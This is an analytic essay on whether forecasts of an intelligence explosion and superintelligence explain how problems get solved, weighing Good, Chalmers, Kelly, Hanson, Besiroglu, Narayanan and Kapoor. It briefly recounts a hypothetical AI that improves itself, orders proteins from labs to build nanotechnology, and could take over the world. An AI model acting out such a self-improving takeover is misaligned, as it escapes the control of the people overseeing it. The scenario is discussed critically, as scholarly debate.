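# Does an intelligence explosion need a concrete mechanism? The critique of "superintelligence" as an explanation of problem-solving

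## What is claimed about superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Superintelligence means a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. People who forecast an intelligence explosion usually expect it to produce superintelligence, and many of them expect superintelligence to cure diseases, end poverty and transform science. Belief in such a "fast takeoff" is widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety, according to the economics writer Noah Smith's introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), an essay by the sceptic Ramez Naam.

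Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often leave out how it would happen. Critics object that the word "superintelligence" then explains nothing, since it names an ability to solve problems without describing how they are solved. Some defenders answer that one can predict a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. Others say the steps are already known, because machines that think faster than people, in many copies and with large resources, get more work done. Who is right depends a good deal on the forecast in question, since several different forecasts go by the same name.

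### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the passage at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and remarks that many people have since questioned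 the word "unquestionably".

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a stricter form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is that, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

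Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. His endpoint is well beyond superintelligence in the ordinary sense, since a system could beat every human expert by a wide margin without surpassing them by as much as people surpass mice.

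The key step in Good's argument is the third premise, which depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks this is the most promising premise for an opponent to challenge. Without proportionate increases, each generation of machines could design a better one without ever producing an explosion. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the twenty-fifth is more than ten times as intelligent as the starting point. But Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, intelligence levels off a little more than a fifth above where it began, however many generations follow.

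Yudkowsky asks what returns an AI system gets when it puts its thinking into improving its own thinking. Poor returns lead to an "intelligence fizzle", in which engineers can build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann but a million such machines achieve little more than one. Middling returns lead to an "intelligence combustion", a gradual rise in economic growth as machines take on more of the world's mental work. An explosion requires high returns that are quickly reinvested. Good's argument alone does not settle which of these outcomes to expect.

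Good had a mechanism in mind for the first machine. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he hoped to explain some of its behaviour with a theory of how groups of brain cells work together. He offered no mechanism for the later machines, which other machines would design, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Critics complain of this gap, which Good acknowledged from the start.

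### Three forms of superintelligence

"Much better than the best humans" can mean several things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and a reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises them:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, but much faster. A mind that ran ten thousand times as fast as a brain would live through the four years of a doctorate in about three and a half hours.
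- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing organisation. Today's scientific community with a million times as many members would be an example.
- **Quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, whatever their numbers. It would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to chimpanzees.

The guide compares the ways of being better to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes. The differences become clear when there is a particular job to do. Someone who thinks and types ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once will find it only a little sooner than one would. Adding people helps most when the work splits into parts they can do at the same time.

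Bostrom did not think the distinction between the three forms mattered much in the long run, because any one of them could eventually build the other two. It matters more to someone who wants to know how a problem gets solved. Speed and numbers are quantities, so one can work out which stages of a project a tenfold speed-up would shorten and which it would not. Quality does not allow the same analysis. *Superintelligence 5* notes that it is not obvious how one would even multiply qualitative intelligence by a given factor.

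Computing speed could also explode. Chalmers quotes an early version of this idea from Yudkowsky, who later abandoned the estimate behind it. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems as able as people take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Physics would stop the process long before speed became infinite. The machines would become faster but no more intelligent, which is why Chalmers treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent.

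### Three separate claims

Yudkowsky illustrates the explosive case with a short story. An AI system rewrites its own software, or gets hold of far more hardware. It becomes intelligent enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within seventy-two hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. Soon it has its own nanotechnology and much faster processors. Yudkowsky offers this as one end of a range of possibilities and warns that any such story brings in a large number of extra assumptions. It also moves, within a few sentences, through three claims that need separate support:

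- (a) AI can do the research that improves AI.
- (b) The result is systems that think far better or far faster than people.
- (c) Such systems quickly solve problems outside AI, such as disease, energy or poverty.

Suppose a company decides to build a very capable AI system in order to cure Alzheimer's disease. Its current systems take over all of its AI research, so (a) is true. But each round of improvement is half the size of the last, as in Chalmers's series, and the final system is only about as good at biology as a competent neurologist, so (b) is false. Now suppose instead that the gains continue until the company has a system that out-thinks every living biologist, and this system designs a drug that would regrow lost neurons. Because Alzheimer's develops slowly, a trial has to follow patients for years to show whether the drug works, and then someone has to manufacture it and get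 it to tens of millions of people. After a decade, most patients are no better off. In this case the company has a superintelligence, but (c) is still false because it requires the solution to come quickly.

Some people who accept (c) also worry about the delay in this example. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, states (c) about as strongly as anyone, claiming that superintelligence would speed up medicine enormously and devise "cures for all diseases", including Alzheimer's. Yet he doubts that systems just short of human-level general AI would lower death rates quickly, because many new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach the whole world. A critic will ask how a more capable system would avoid these delays.

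Chalmers gives the clearest account of what would have to connect the claims. Instead of "intelligence", he speaks of two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, in that systems with more of it are better at making systems with more of it. Programming ability might be like this. H is a capacity people actually care about, such as the ability to do science. An explosion in G increases H too only if large enough increases in G reliably bring increases in H, and Chalmers insists that whether they do is a substantive question for every H one might name. He thinks scientific ability is a likelier candidate for such a link than happiness is. Even with such a link, a capacity has to be used, in circumstances that allow it to have an effect. The ability to find a cure is an H, for example, but having that ability does not by itself rid a population of the disease.

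Some defenders of (c) build this unevenness into their forecasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. It treats the intelligence explosion, the burst of new technology that follows and the later industrial expansion as separate stages, each with its own argument. It predicts that progress will speed up most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

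Something like (c) could also happen without any mind smarter than a human. Yudkowsky cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run scanned copies of human brains as workers and the world economy doubles in months. Yudkowsky insists that a general economic speed-up like this is a different thesis from Good's.

Claim (b) also comes in stronger and weaker versions, and much of the sceptical literature addresses a strong one. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the view that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He points out that this would require very fast growth. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years with a doubling every two years. Many advocates have in mind hyperbolic growth, which is steeper still and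 approaches infinity at a fixed date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is up a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Real quantities sometimes follow such a curve for a while, as world population did for part of the twentieth century. A famous model published in 1960 projected that population would become infinite in 2026 if the trend held.

Thorstad is right that a claim this large needs a great deal of evidence, but (b) can be true even if that claim is false. A burst of improvement that lasted two or three years and then stalled could produce systems far better than any human researcher, without growth ever approaching infinity. Thorstad also allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge.

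### What the demand for a mechanism asks of each claim

A mechanism consists of the parts, activities and order of steps that produce a result. A mechanism for (a) would explain how AI work leads to better AI: which systems choose the experiments, write the code and judge the results, how much computing power they need, and what people still have to do. Anyone with access to an AI company can observe much of this.

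Meeting the demand for (b) means explaining what makes each generation better than the last and giving a reason to expect that the gains will not shrink. A defender can give figures if the answer is speed or numbers, but if it is quality, may have nothing to offer beyond Good's remark that he could not guess the principles.

To support (c), a defender has to explain how a superintelligence would end Alzheimer's disease or poverty, which involves patients, factories, laws and the people who would have to agree. A complete plan of an automated AI laboratory covers none of these, so a defender who has explained (a) in full detail still has to explain (c). Slow clinical trials, in turn, are no evidence against (a) or (b), and critics who treat them as such conflate the claims, just as the forecasters do.

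### Where AI stands in late 2026

Claim (a) is already partly true. Anthropic said in May that its AI model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. Salvaggio (2026), who is somewhat sceptical of the industry's wider story, reports this figure in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In September, a group including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published the white paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at this research, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, according to Olson (2026) in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes weeks.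 They also call an explosion far from certain, and say that limits on computing power, research tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent it. Earlier that month, Pachocki had written that models would soon be able to improve themselves without human intervention, as Insurance Journal reported in *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026).

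## The objection that "superintelligence" does not say how problems get solved

Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain in *AI as Social Technology* that people who write about artificial general intelligence treat it less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone, the substance with which alchemists hoped to turn base metals into gold. They take the phrase from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Critics have been making versions of this complaint for almost twenty years, but for different reasons. Kevin Kelly thinks intelligence alone is not enough to solve problems. Robin Hanson thinks there is no single place where anyone could improve intelligence. Others think intelligence is the wrong thing to track. An answer to one critic may not answer the others.

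### Kelly: intelligence is not work

Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word "thinkism" in late 2008 in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. It names the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. His target was the Singularity, a supposed moment at which self-improving machines begin to make progress so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Its forecasters told much the same story as Yudkowsky about protein folding and nanotechnology. Kelly supposed that a machine smarter than any person appeared on 12 February 2045 and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "not much". The argument runs roughly as follows:

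1. Forecasters expect a superintelligence to solve problems such as ageing within days, or at most a few years, of its arrival.
2. That could happen only if thought were the one thing people lacked for solving them.
3. People also lack data. Getting it takes experiments, prototypes and failures, and many experiments can go no faster than the living cells or machines under study.
4. So a superintelligence will not solve these problems that quickly.

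Kelly calls the forecasters' mistake "a confusion between intelligence and work". But he sees nothing in physics or in the human mind that rules out a machine smarter than people, thinks one could well arrive before 2045, and expects it to speed up discovery significantly. He grants much of claim (b), that AI will come to think far better than people, and disputes the word "quickly" in claim (c), about problems outside AI. His conclusion is therefore narrower than it sounds. MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose forecast already allows for slow experiments, could accept most of his argument. Kelly's premises rule out a cure within a week, but ruling out a cure within ten years would also require figures for how many experiments it would take and how long each would last.

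Kelly's later restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, says that intelligence "is needed but is not sufficient". Besides data and experience, his list of what else is needed now includes imagination, perseverance and intuition, which he expects humans to supply. The additions weaken his case because imagination and intuition are mental abilities, which a superintelligence would presumably have. Kelly can count them as extras only because he now equates intelligence with IQ. The original list does not have this problem, since running an experiment takes more than thinking.

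In another essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly applies the argument to AI research. He argues that inventing a better kind of mind takes experiments, data and trial and error, so a machine cannot design a smarter machine by thinking alone. This challenges the feedback loop that is supposed to lead from (a), AI doing AI research, to (b). The argument is weaker for AI research than for medicine, because AI experiments run on computers and do not have to wait for cells to grow, though they still take time and computing power.

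### Anissimov: fewer experiments, done faster

The futurist writer Michael Anissimov answered Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013). He agrees that science needs experiments, but disputes how many it needs and how long they have to take.

Anissimov suggests that a better mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. His evidence is that people have often had all the pieces of an invention without putting them together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the technology to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Around 100 BC somebody built the Antikythera mechanism, a device of about thirty bronze gears that showed the positions of the Sun, the Moon and the five known planets, and nothing of similar complexity followed for more than 1,400 years. People can also draw correct conclusions from very little information. In one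 study, half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits.

He lists four ways to speed up experimental work: do each experiment faster, use less material, run many experiments in parallel, and choose better ones. Existing laboratory robots can test 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each, and he imagines warehouses full of these robots. An AI system could also copy itself thousands or millions of times and think far faster than a person.

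The historical cases are weaker than they look. Anissimov picks inventions for which people seem to have lacked only the idea, but others were conceived before anyone had the means to build them. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in the 1830s and never managed to build it. Even the gears are a doubtful example, since Anissimov allows that a Greek world of four or five million people may have been too small to produce such machines, in which case it lacked workshops rather than cleverness. Viewers recognise Napoleon in 42 pixels because they have seen him many times before, whereas a scientist facing an unfamiliar disease has no such memory to draw on.

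Anissimov also points to the Second World War, which brought radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years. He guesses that innovation ran at three or four times its pre-war rate. But he attributes this to more money, more scientists, harder work and the benefits of putting able people together, and none of these made anyone more intelligent. The example may support a forecast of rapid progress, but only by showing what more work can achieve, and Kelly's point was to separate work from intelligence.

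The laboratory robots are a better answer because it is clear which stage they shorten. A machine that tests 1,536 compounds at a time can test a million in about 650 rounds. It is also clear what they can't shorten, since following patients for five years takes five years, however many are in the trial.

Kelly and Anissimov still disagree about quantities that neither of them supplies. Kelly asserts that defeating death would take many generations of experiments on living organisms. Anissimov writes that "we really don't know" how hard it would be, and that neither side should be highly confident. But by the end of his essay, he describes superintelligences quickly overcoming the difficulties of biology, which shows the same confidence he had warned against.

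### Hanson: no one place to improve

Hanson, the economist with the model of scanned brains at work, wrote his objection in 2014 on his blog Overcoming Bias after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He finds it plausible that machines will eventually outdo people at nearly every mental task. What he cannot believe in is a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that is at first usually weaker than a single person and, within weeks, is strong enough to take over the world. His argument has these steps:

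1. Intelligence is ability at mental tasks, averaged over many of them, and a brain or computer gets it by combining many good modules, parts that each handle some piece of the work.
2. So a system that is much better than its rivals across a wide range of tasks needs much better versions of thousands of modules.
3. The rest of the world is already improving such modules as well as it can, and usually sells the results.
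4. One small project cannot make that many improvements faster than everyone else put together.
5. So no small project will pull far ahead of the world in a few weeks.

Better software does help people write better software, as Good's argument requires. But Hanson points out that this gives a project no great advantage if the feedback is nearly as strong outside it. The project could keep its improvements secret, but then it would lose the revenue it needs to grow. He adds that in his nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable choice of overall design do hugely better than another, and that getting many details right mattered more.

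Hanson imagines someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful, and that it has something to do with iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry in his workshop, carries it to the town square and threatens everybody with it. That seems silly to us because we know that industry is spread over thousands of places, needed thousands of inventions, and could not be wielded by one person. The medieval listener has only the noun, which sounds like the name of an object. Hanson thinks people make the same mistake when they picture a superintelligence as a thing that one project could invent.

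Hanson's argument attacks only the version of (b) in which a single system leaves everyone else behind. He accepts that smarter machines could greatly raise the growth rate of the whole economy. Every premise in his argument could still be true if thousands of companies improved their systems together and cured one disease after another.

Hanson's second premise looks weaker now than when he wrote. A developer can train one language model and find that it has improved at translation, programming and law together, without building a module for each. Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar point on his podcast in 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, two former AI forecasters who had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel said that turning a raw language model into a competent chatbot took only about 1% more computing power, and that teaching models to reason had also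 taken few resources. Besiroglu replied that it looks that way only in hindsight. Anyone who wanted a reasoning model in 2015 would first have needed tens of thousands of specialised chips, trillions of words of text and ways of making the model run fast enough to be useful. His account gives up part of Hanson's second premise, since it allows one step to improve many abilities at once, but it keeps the lesson of the blacksmith, since a whole industry must first make that step possible.

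The fourth premise depends on the project being small. A developer with as many artificial researchers as Chan and colleagues foresee would have more than a tiny fraction of the world's research effort. Its competitors might have similar systems, so its share would depend heavily on how long it had them to itself. Hanson also guessed that software might take centuries to rival human abilities. That guess looks much less plausible now, but the argument does not rely on it.

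### Horsepower and power

Besiroglu told Patel that talk of an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Machines did come to deliver far more mechanical power. But farming, transport, law and finance changed too, people moved into cities, and these changes supported one another. As an argument:

1. Growth in the Industrial Revolution came from many complementary changes, and the increase in mechanical power was only one of them.
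2. Growth from AI will likewise depend on new supply chains, on innovations in other industries and on demand for new products.
3. A shortage of good reasoning is not the main thing that limits growth today.
4. So a forecast that follows only the rise of intelligence leaves out much of what would produce the growth.

Besiroglu and Erdil, who argue this way, still expect AI to cause explosive economic growth, of around 30% a year compared with the usual 3%. Besiroglu's reasoning starts from Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000 and performs roughly as many operations per second as some estimates give for a human brain. If the chip ran software as capable as a brain, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year. It would pay for itself within a year, its owner could buy another, and the economy might double in something like a year. The calculation makes the large assumption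 that such software exists, but it does not assume superintelligence. AI workers of ordinary human ability are enough if they are cheap and people can keep making more of them.

So the horsepower comparison is an objection to (b) as an explanation for the sweeping economic change that people associate with (c), not to the change itself. Besiroglu thinks superintelligence is a coherent idea and expects such systems to exist, but he has little use for the concept because growth could take off without a superintelligence, and a very slow or expensive one might not affect growth at all. He and Erdil also doubt that better software alone could dramatically speed up AI research, but that is a separate argument about (a) and (b), and someone could accept the horsepower comparison without it.

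Patel exposed a weakness in the objection by asking whether a million extra John von Neumanns would raise growth more than a million extra people picked at random. Erdil agreed that the effect would be much greater. The quality of thinking therefore matters to growth, but how much it matters is an open question that an analogy cannot settle. Erdil asks for the same precision from people who think growth will stay slow. An economist who expects a slow sector to hold back the economy should name the sector, give its share of the economy and estimate how much it would limit the rest.

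Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, want to replace intelligence with something else. The two computer scientists hold that what matters for AI's effects is power, by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment. Their argument can be put like this:

1. How far AI changes the world depends on power.
2. People owe most of their power to knowledge, tools and technology, and AI is a further tool.
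3. People who use AI gain the benefit of what it can do, so one should compare AI with people who have AI.
4. So the fact that an AI system beats unaided people at mental tasks does not show that it will have more power than people do.

They write that modern humans are, in a sense, already "superintelligent" compared with humans before technology. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, had drawn a similar distinction between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems using things like technological artefacts. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved a lot. Techne also varies more from person to person, and Jebari and Lundborg infer that machines would probably overtake it over a long period rather than in a sudden explosion.

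Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They deny that power has to follow, because people can limit what a capable system can do, so they mainly dispute the step from (b) to (c). But they also dispute (b) itself, predicting that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do in both areas, and that people have nearly reached that limit.

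The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that nothing places this limit at the human level. It compares the prediction to learning that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. Forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to measure it. He identified a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best, and the forecasting site Metaculus later found better ways to combine many people's estimates. These advances make it unlikely that forecasters had reached their limit in 1980, but they came largely from better methods and teamwork, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as part of human ability. The AI Futures Project also concedes that forecasting may have little room left to improve.

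Replacing "intelligence" with "power" describes AI's effects more directly but explains them less well, because power is closer to the outcome. If power is the ability to modify one's environment, then "the system changed the world because it had great power" hardly explains anything. Distinguishing power from intelligence is still useful because it leads us to ask how a capable system would gain power, and who would give it money, machines and permission to act. The distinction need not reassure people who fear more capable successors. In a 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Hanson remarked that they have the same reason to worry whether those successors' capacities come from intelligence or raw physical power.

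Narayanan and Kapoor have since criticised their own side of the debate as well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani object to people who treat superintelligence as so powerful that no obstacle is worth discussing. They are also impatient with critics who point out that clinical trials take years and consider the matter closed. They treat a bottleneck, a stage that limits the whole process however much the other stages improve, as the start of the analysis. They then ask whether drug testing could be made faster, which is close to what Anissimov had asked Kelly.

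### One company, four complaints

The company that wants to cure Alzheimer's disease shows that these objections are independent. Suppose its system out-thinks every living biologist and has designed a promising drug. Kelly would object that the drug still needs a long trial, even if the company had no competitors and unlimited money. If a trial took only an afternoon, his objection would no longer apply to the drug. Hanson would still ask how this company got so far ahead of all the others, though patients might not care about the answer, since they would have the drug either way.

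Besiroglu could accept both the drug and the company's lead but still deny that they amount to an economic transformation, which would require changes in many other industries. He could also suggest that a million competent artificial researchers might have found the drug without a genius among them. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask who controls the system, and would point out that biologists who work with it can use its abilities too.

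### Does "more intelligent" mean anything?

Some critics go further and reject the comparison itself. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help.

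The best-known reply is a parody dated 1 April, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017). It adapts the usual arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine can ever be larger than a human. It argues that "human-level largeness" could refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", so every machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. It also claims that human size has no limit, because people can stand on chairs or on each other's shoulders. Finally, it recommends research on stilts, on the grounds that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a human together.

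The AI Futures Project uses the parody against Narayanan and Kapoor. It is hard to decide whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was smarter than a tree shrew, and ignoring this would lead to bad predictions about Mozart and the shrew.

The parody succeeds on this point. A quantity with many dimensions still allows clear comparisons when one thing is far ahead on nearly all of them. The definition of superintelligence requires a lead at nearly all mental tasks, so it can still be met if squirrels are better at remembering where they buried their acorns. Kelly also needs such comparisons, because he cannot argue that greater intelligence would fail to solve a problem by itself unless "greater intelligence" means something. His 2008 argument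 is therefore stronger without his later argument against them.

The joke about the human and the machine together is also fair. A team that includes an AI system need never do worse than the system alone, however little its human members contribute, because they can always defer to it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess a person paired with a program can hardly do better than to accept its moves. But a person who adds no skill may still be able to overrule the program or switch it off. Narayanan and Kapoor care mainly about this kind of control, which the parody leaves out.

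Another of the paper's mock arguments is that nobody will ever build a machine larger than an adult human, because biologists cannot fully explain how a fertilised egg grows into an adult. Shipbuilders never needed that explanation, and AI developers may not need to know how brains produce intelligence in order to build something more intelligent. But shipbuilders did need to know how to build ships, so the analogy answers the demand for an account of the human mechanism but not the demand for some mechanism.

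It also doesn't answer most of the critics. Hanson defines intelligence and builds his argument on that definition, Besiroglu grants that superintelligence is coherent, and Kelly's original post assumes that a machine could be smarter than people. They object that greater intelligence wouldn't explain how problems get solved. A jumbo jet is much larger than a person, but it can cross the ocean because it has wings, engines and fuel, which a warehouse of the same size lacks. Someone who predicted in 1800 that machines would one day be far larger than people would have been right, but couldn't have concluded from this that any of them would fly.

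## What counts as a mechanism, and when an explanation is empty

An explanation is empty when it only renames the ability it was meant to explain. Philosophers of science have a standard example from the end of Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to put the senses to sleep. "Virtue" here means a power, so he is saying that opium makes people sleep because it has the power to do so. Critics think people make the same mistake when they explain how a problem was solved by saying that whatever solved it was superintelligent.

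### What the candidate got right

Philosophers disagree about whether the candidate's answer is completely empty. Suppose a patient takes opium dissolved in brandy and falls asleep. The cause might have been the brandy, the late hour, or the patient's faith in the medicine. Someone who says it was the opium rejects these other explanations, and could be wrong.

Philosophers call the power to cause sleep a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. *Dispositions, states and causes* (Cummins, 1974) summarises what the philosopher D. M. Armstrong called a "realist" view of dispositions. An object with a disposition is in some state that causes the behaviour, and that state can in principle be described without mentioning the disposition. On this view, the candidate has claimed that something in opium causes sleep but has not said what it is. Chemists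 identified it in the nineteenth century as morphine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the traditional view of dispositions to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s. On this view, calling a vase fragile implies that it would break if someone dropped it. Some empiricists, including W. V. Quine, went further and held that a disposition is nothing more than such a conditional. If they are right, the candidate has said only that people who took opium would fall asleep, which the examiners already knew.

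The examiners asked why opium causes sleep, and the candidate could at most assure them that an answer exists. If they had instead asked why one particular patient fell asleep, "because opium causes sleep" would have been a reasonable answer, since it identifies the opium, rather than the brandy or the late hour, as the cause.

### Simpler abilities and connected steps

A better answer would explain the power itself. Cummins (1975) points out in *Functional Analysis* that dispositions need explaining because only certain things have them. Sugar dissolves in water and sand does not, so some fact about sugar must account for the difference. Sometimes a general law is enough. A cork released under water rises because it is less dense than water, and Archimedes' principle explains why less dense objects rise.

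To explain a more complicated ability, Cummins recommends breaking it into simpler ones. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker or machine can do one small task and the line puts the tasks in the right order. A person who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe if no instruction takes special skill. Cummins judges such an analysis by how much simpler the component abilities are than the whole, how different in kind they are from it, and how much the whole ability depends on the way they are organised.

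He also gives an example that fails this test. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and these sounds together make up the noise of the whole. This is true but dull, because it explains a noise by smaller noises. An account of superintelligence can be dull in the same way if it attributes a system's discoveries to superhuman creativity and superhuman judgement, which replaces one unexplained power with two. Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many good modules could avoid this problem, but only if the modules do simpler things than the whole.

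*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the best-known definition of mechanisms, as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. If a biologist draws this as a row of stages joined by arrows, each arrow stands for an activity, such as drifting or binding. If nobody can say what activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* recounts other definitions that soon followed, but the relevant feature here is the requirement that parts do things in a certain order. Machamer and colleagues had molecular biology and neurobiology in mind, and left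 open whether the definition also fits social processes.

They call a description with gaps a mechanism sketch, and their history of protein research shows what a sketch is good for and what it lacks. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed where the energy came from and where in the cell the work happened, but it had no step that put the amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order. James Watson filled the gap in 1954 by proposing that the amino acids dropped into differently shaped holes in the molecule RNA. His account was wrong, although it was easy to understand and fitted the available evidence. Zamecnik's incomplete sketch was right about the energy and the location. Detail makes an explanation easier to understand and check, but it doesn't make the explanation more likely to be true.

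Machamer and colleagues say that explanations in each field stop at parts and activities the field regards as unproblematic. Molecular biologists, for example, rarely go below molecules and chemical bonds to quantum physics, and their explanations are still accepted as mechanistic. A defender of superintelligence can therefore stop somewhere too, as long as the stopping point is not the very thing in dispute.

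### "Because it is superintelligent"

In 2012 XiXiDu, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, rewrote an essay in which Yudkowsky attacked "emergence" as an explanation, making "intelligence" the target instead. *The Futility of Intelligence* recommends crossing out the word and seeing what changes. One example is a prediction that an AI system will conquer the world with nanotechnology that it invents through superhuman intelligence. Without "through superhuman intelligence", the sentence is still a prediction of conquest by nanotechnology, and XiXiDu thinks nothing has been lost. Replacing "intelligence" with "magic" makes no difference either.

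Another contributor, Yvain, replied that "intelligent" explains things the way "fast" does. Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast rules out a head start or rivals who weren't trying. Similarly, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out luck, greater numbers and better weapons. A fuller explanation would describe the cheetah's muscles or the general's brain, but people do not always need one.

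Yvain is right that "The system solved it because it is superintelligent" rules out a trivially easy problem, a lucky guess, and a solution supplied by someone else. But the explanation is informative only if there is evidence for the superintelligence apart from the success. Another commenter noted that one in sixteen ordinary generals will win four evenly matched battles in a row. Suppose sixteen of 1,600 generals are geniuses who always win, while the others win half the time. All sixteen geniuses win their four battles, but so do 99 of the others, so a general with four victories is probably just lucky. His record in war games and other officers' opinions of his plans would help show whether he is a genius.

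An AI company can collect this kind of evidence by testing its system on a wide range of problems chosen in advance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, so brilliance at mathematics would be weak evidence of brilliance at chemistry. A true superintelligence would have few weak areas, so it takes more evidence to show that a system is one.

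In *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, XiXiDu concedes that the word has some explanatory power but objects that it does not help anyone estimate how large an AI system's advantage would be, or how likely. This is the better objection. XiXiDu compares the word to the scripts of *Star Trek*, whose writers, according to one of them, put "tech" wherever the crew needed a way out of trouble and had consultants replace it with scientific-sounding words later. Knowing that a cheetah is fast helps a spectator decide which animal to bet on, but predicting when it will arrive requires its speed and the distance. Calling a problem-solver "superintelligent" likewise leaves out how long the work took, what equipment it needed, and whether the same approach would work on the next problem.

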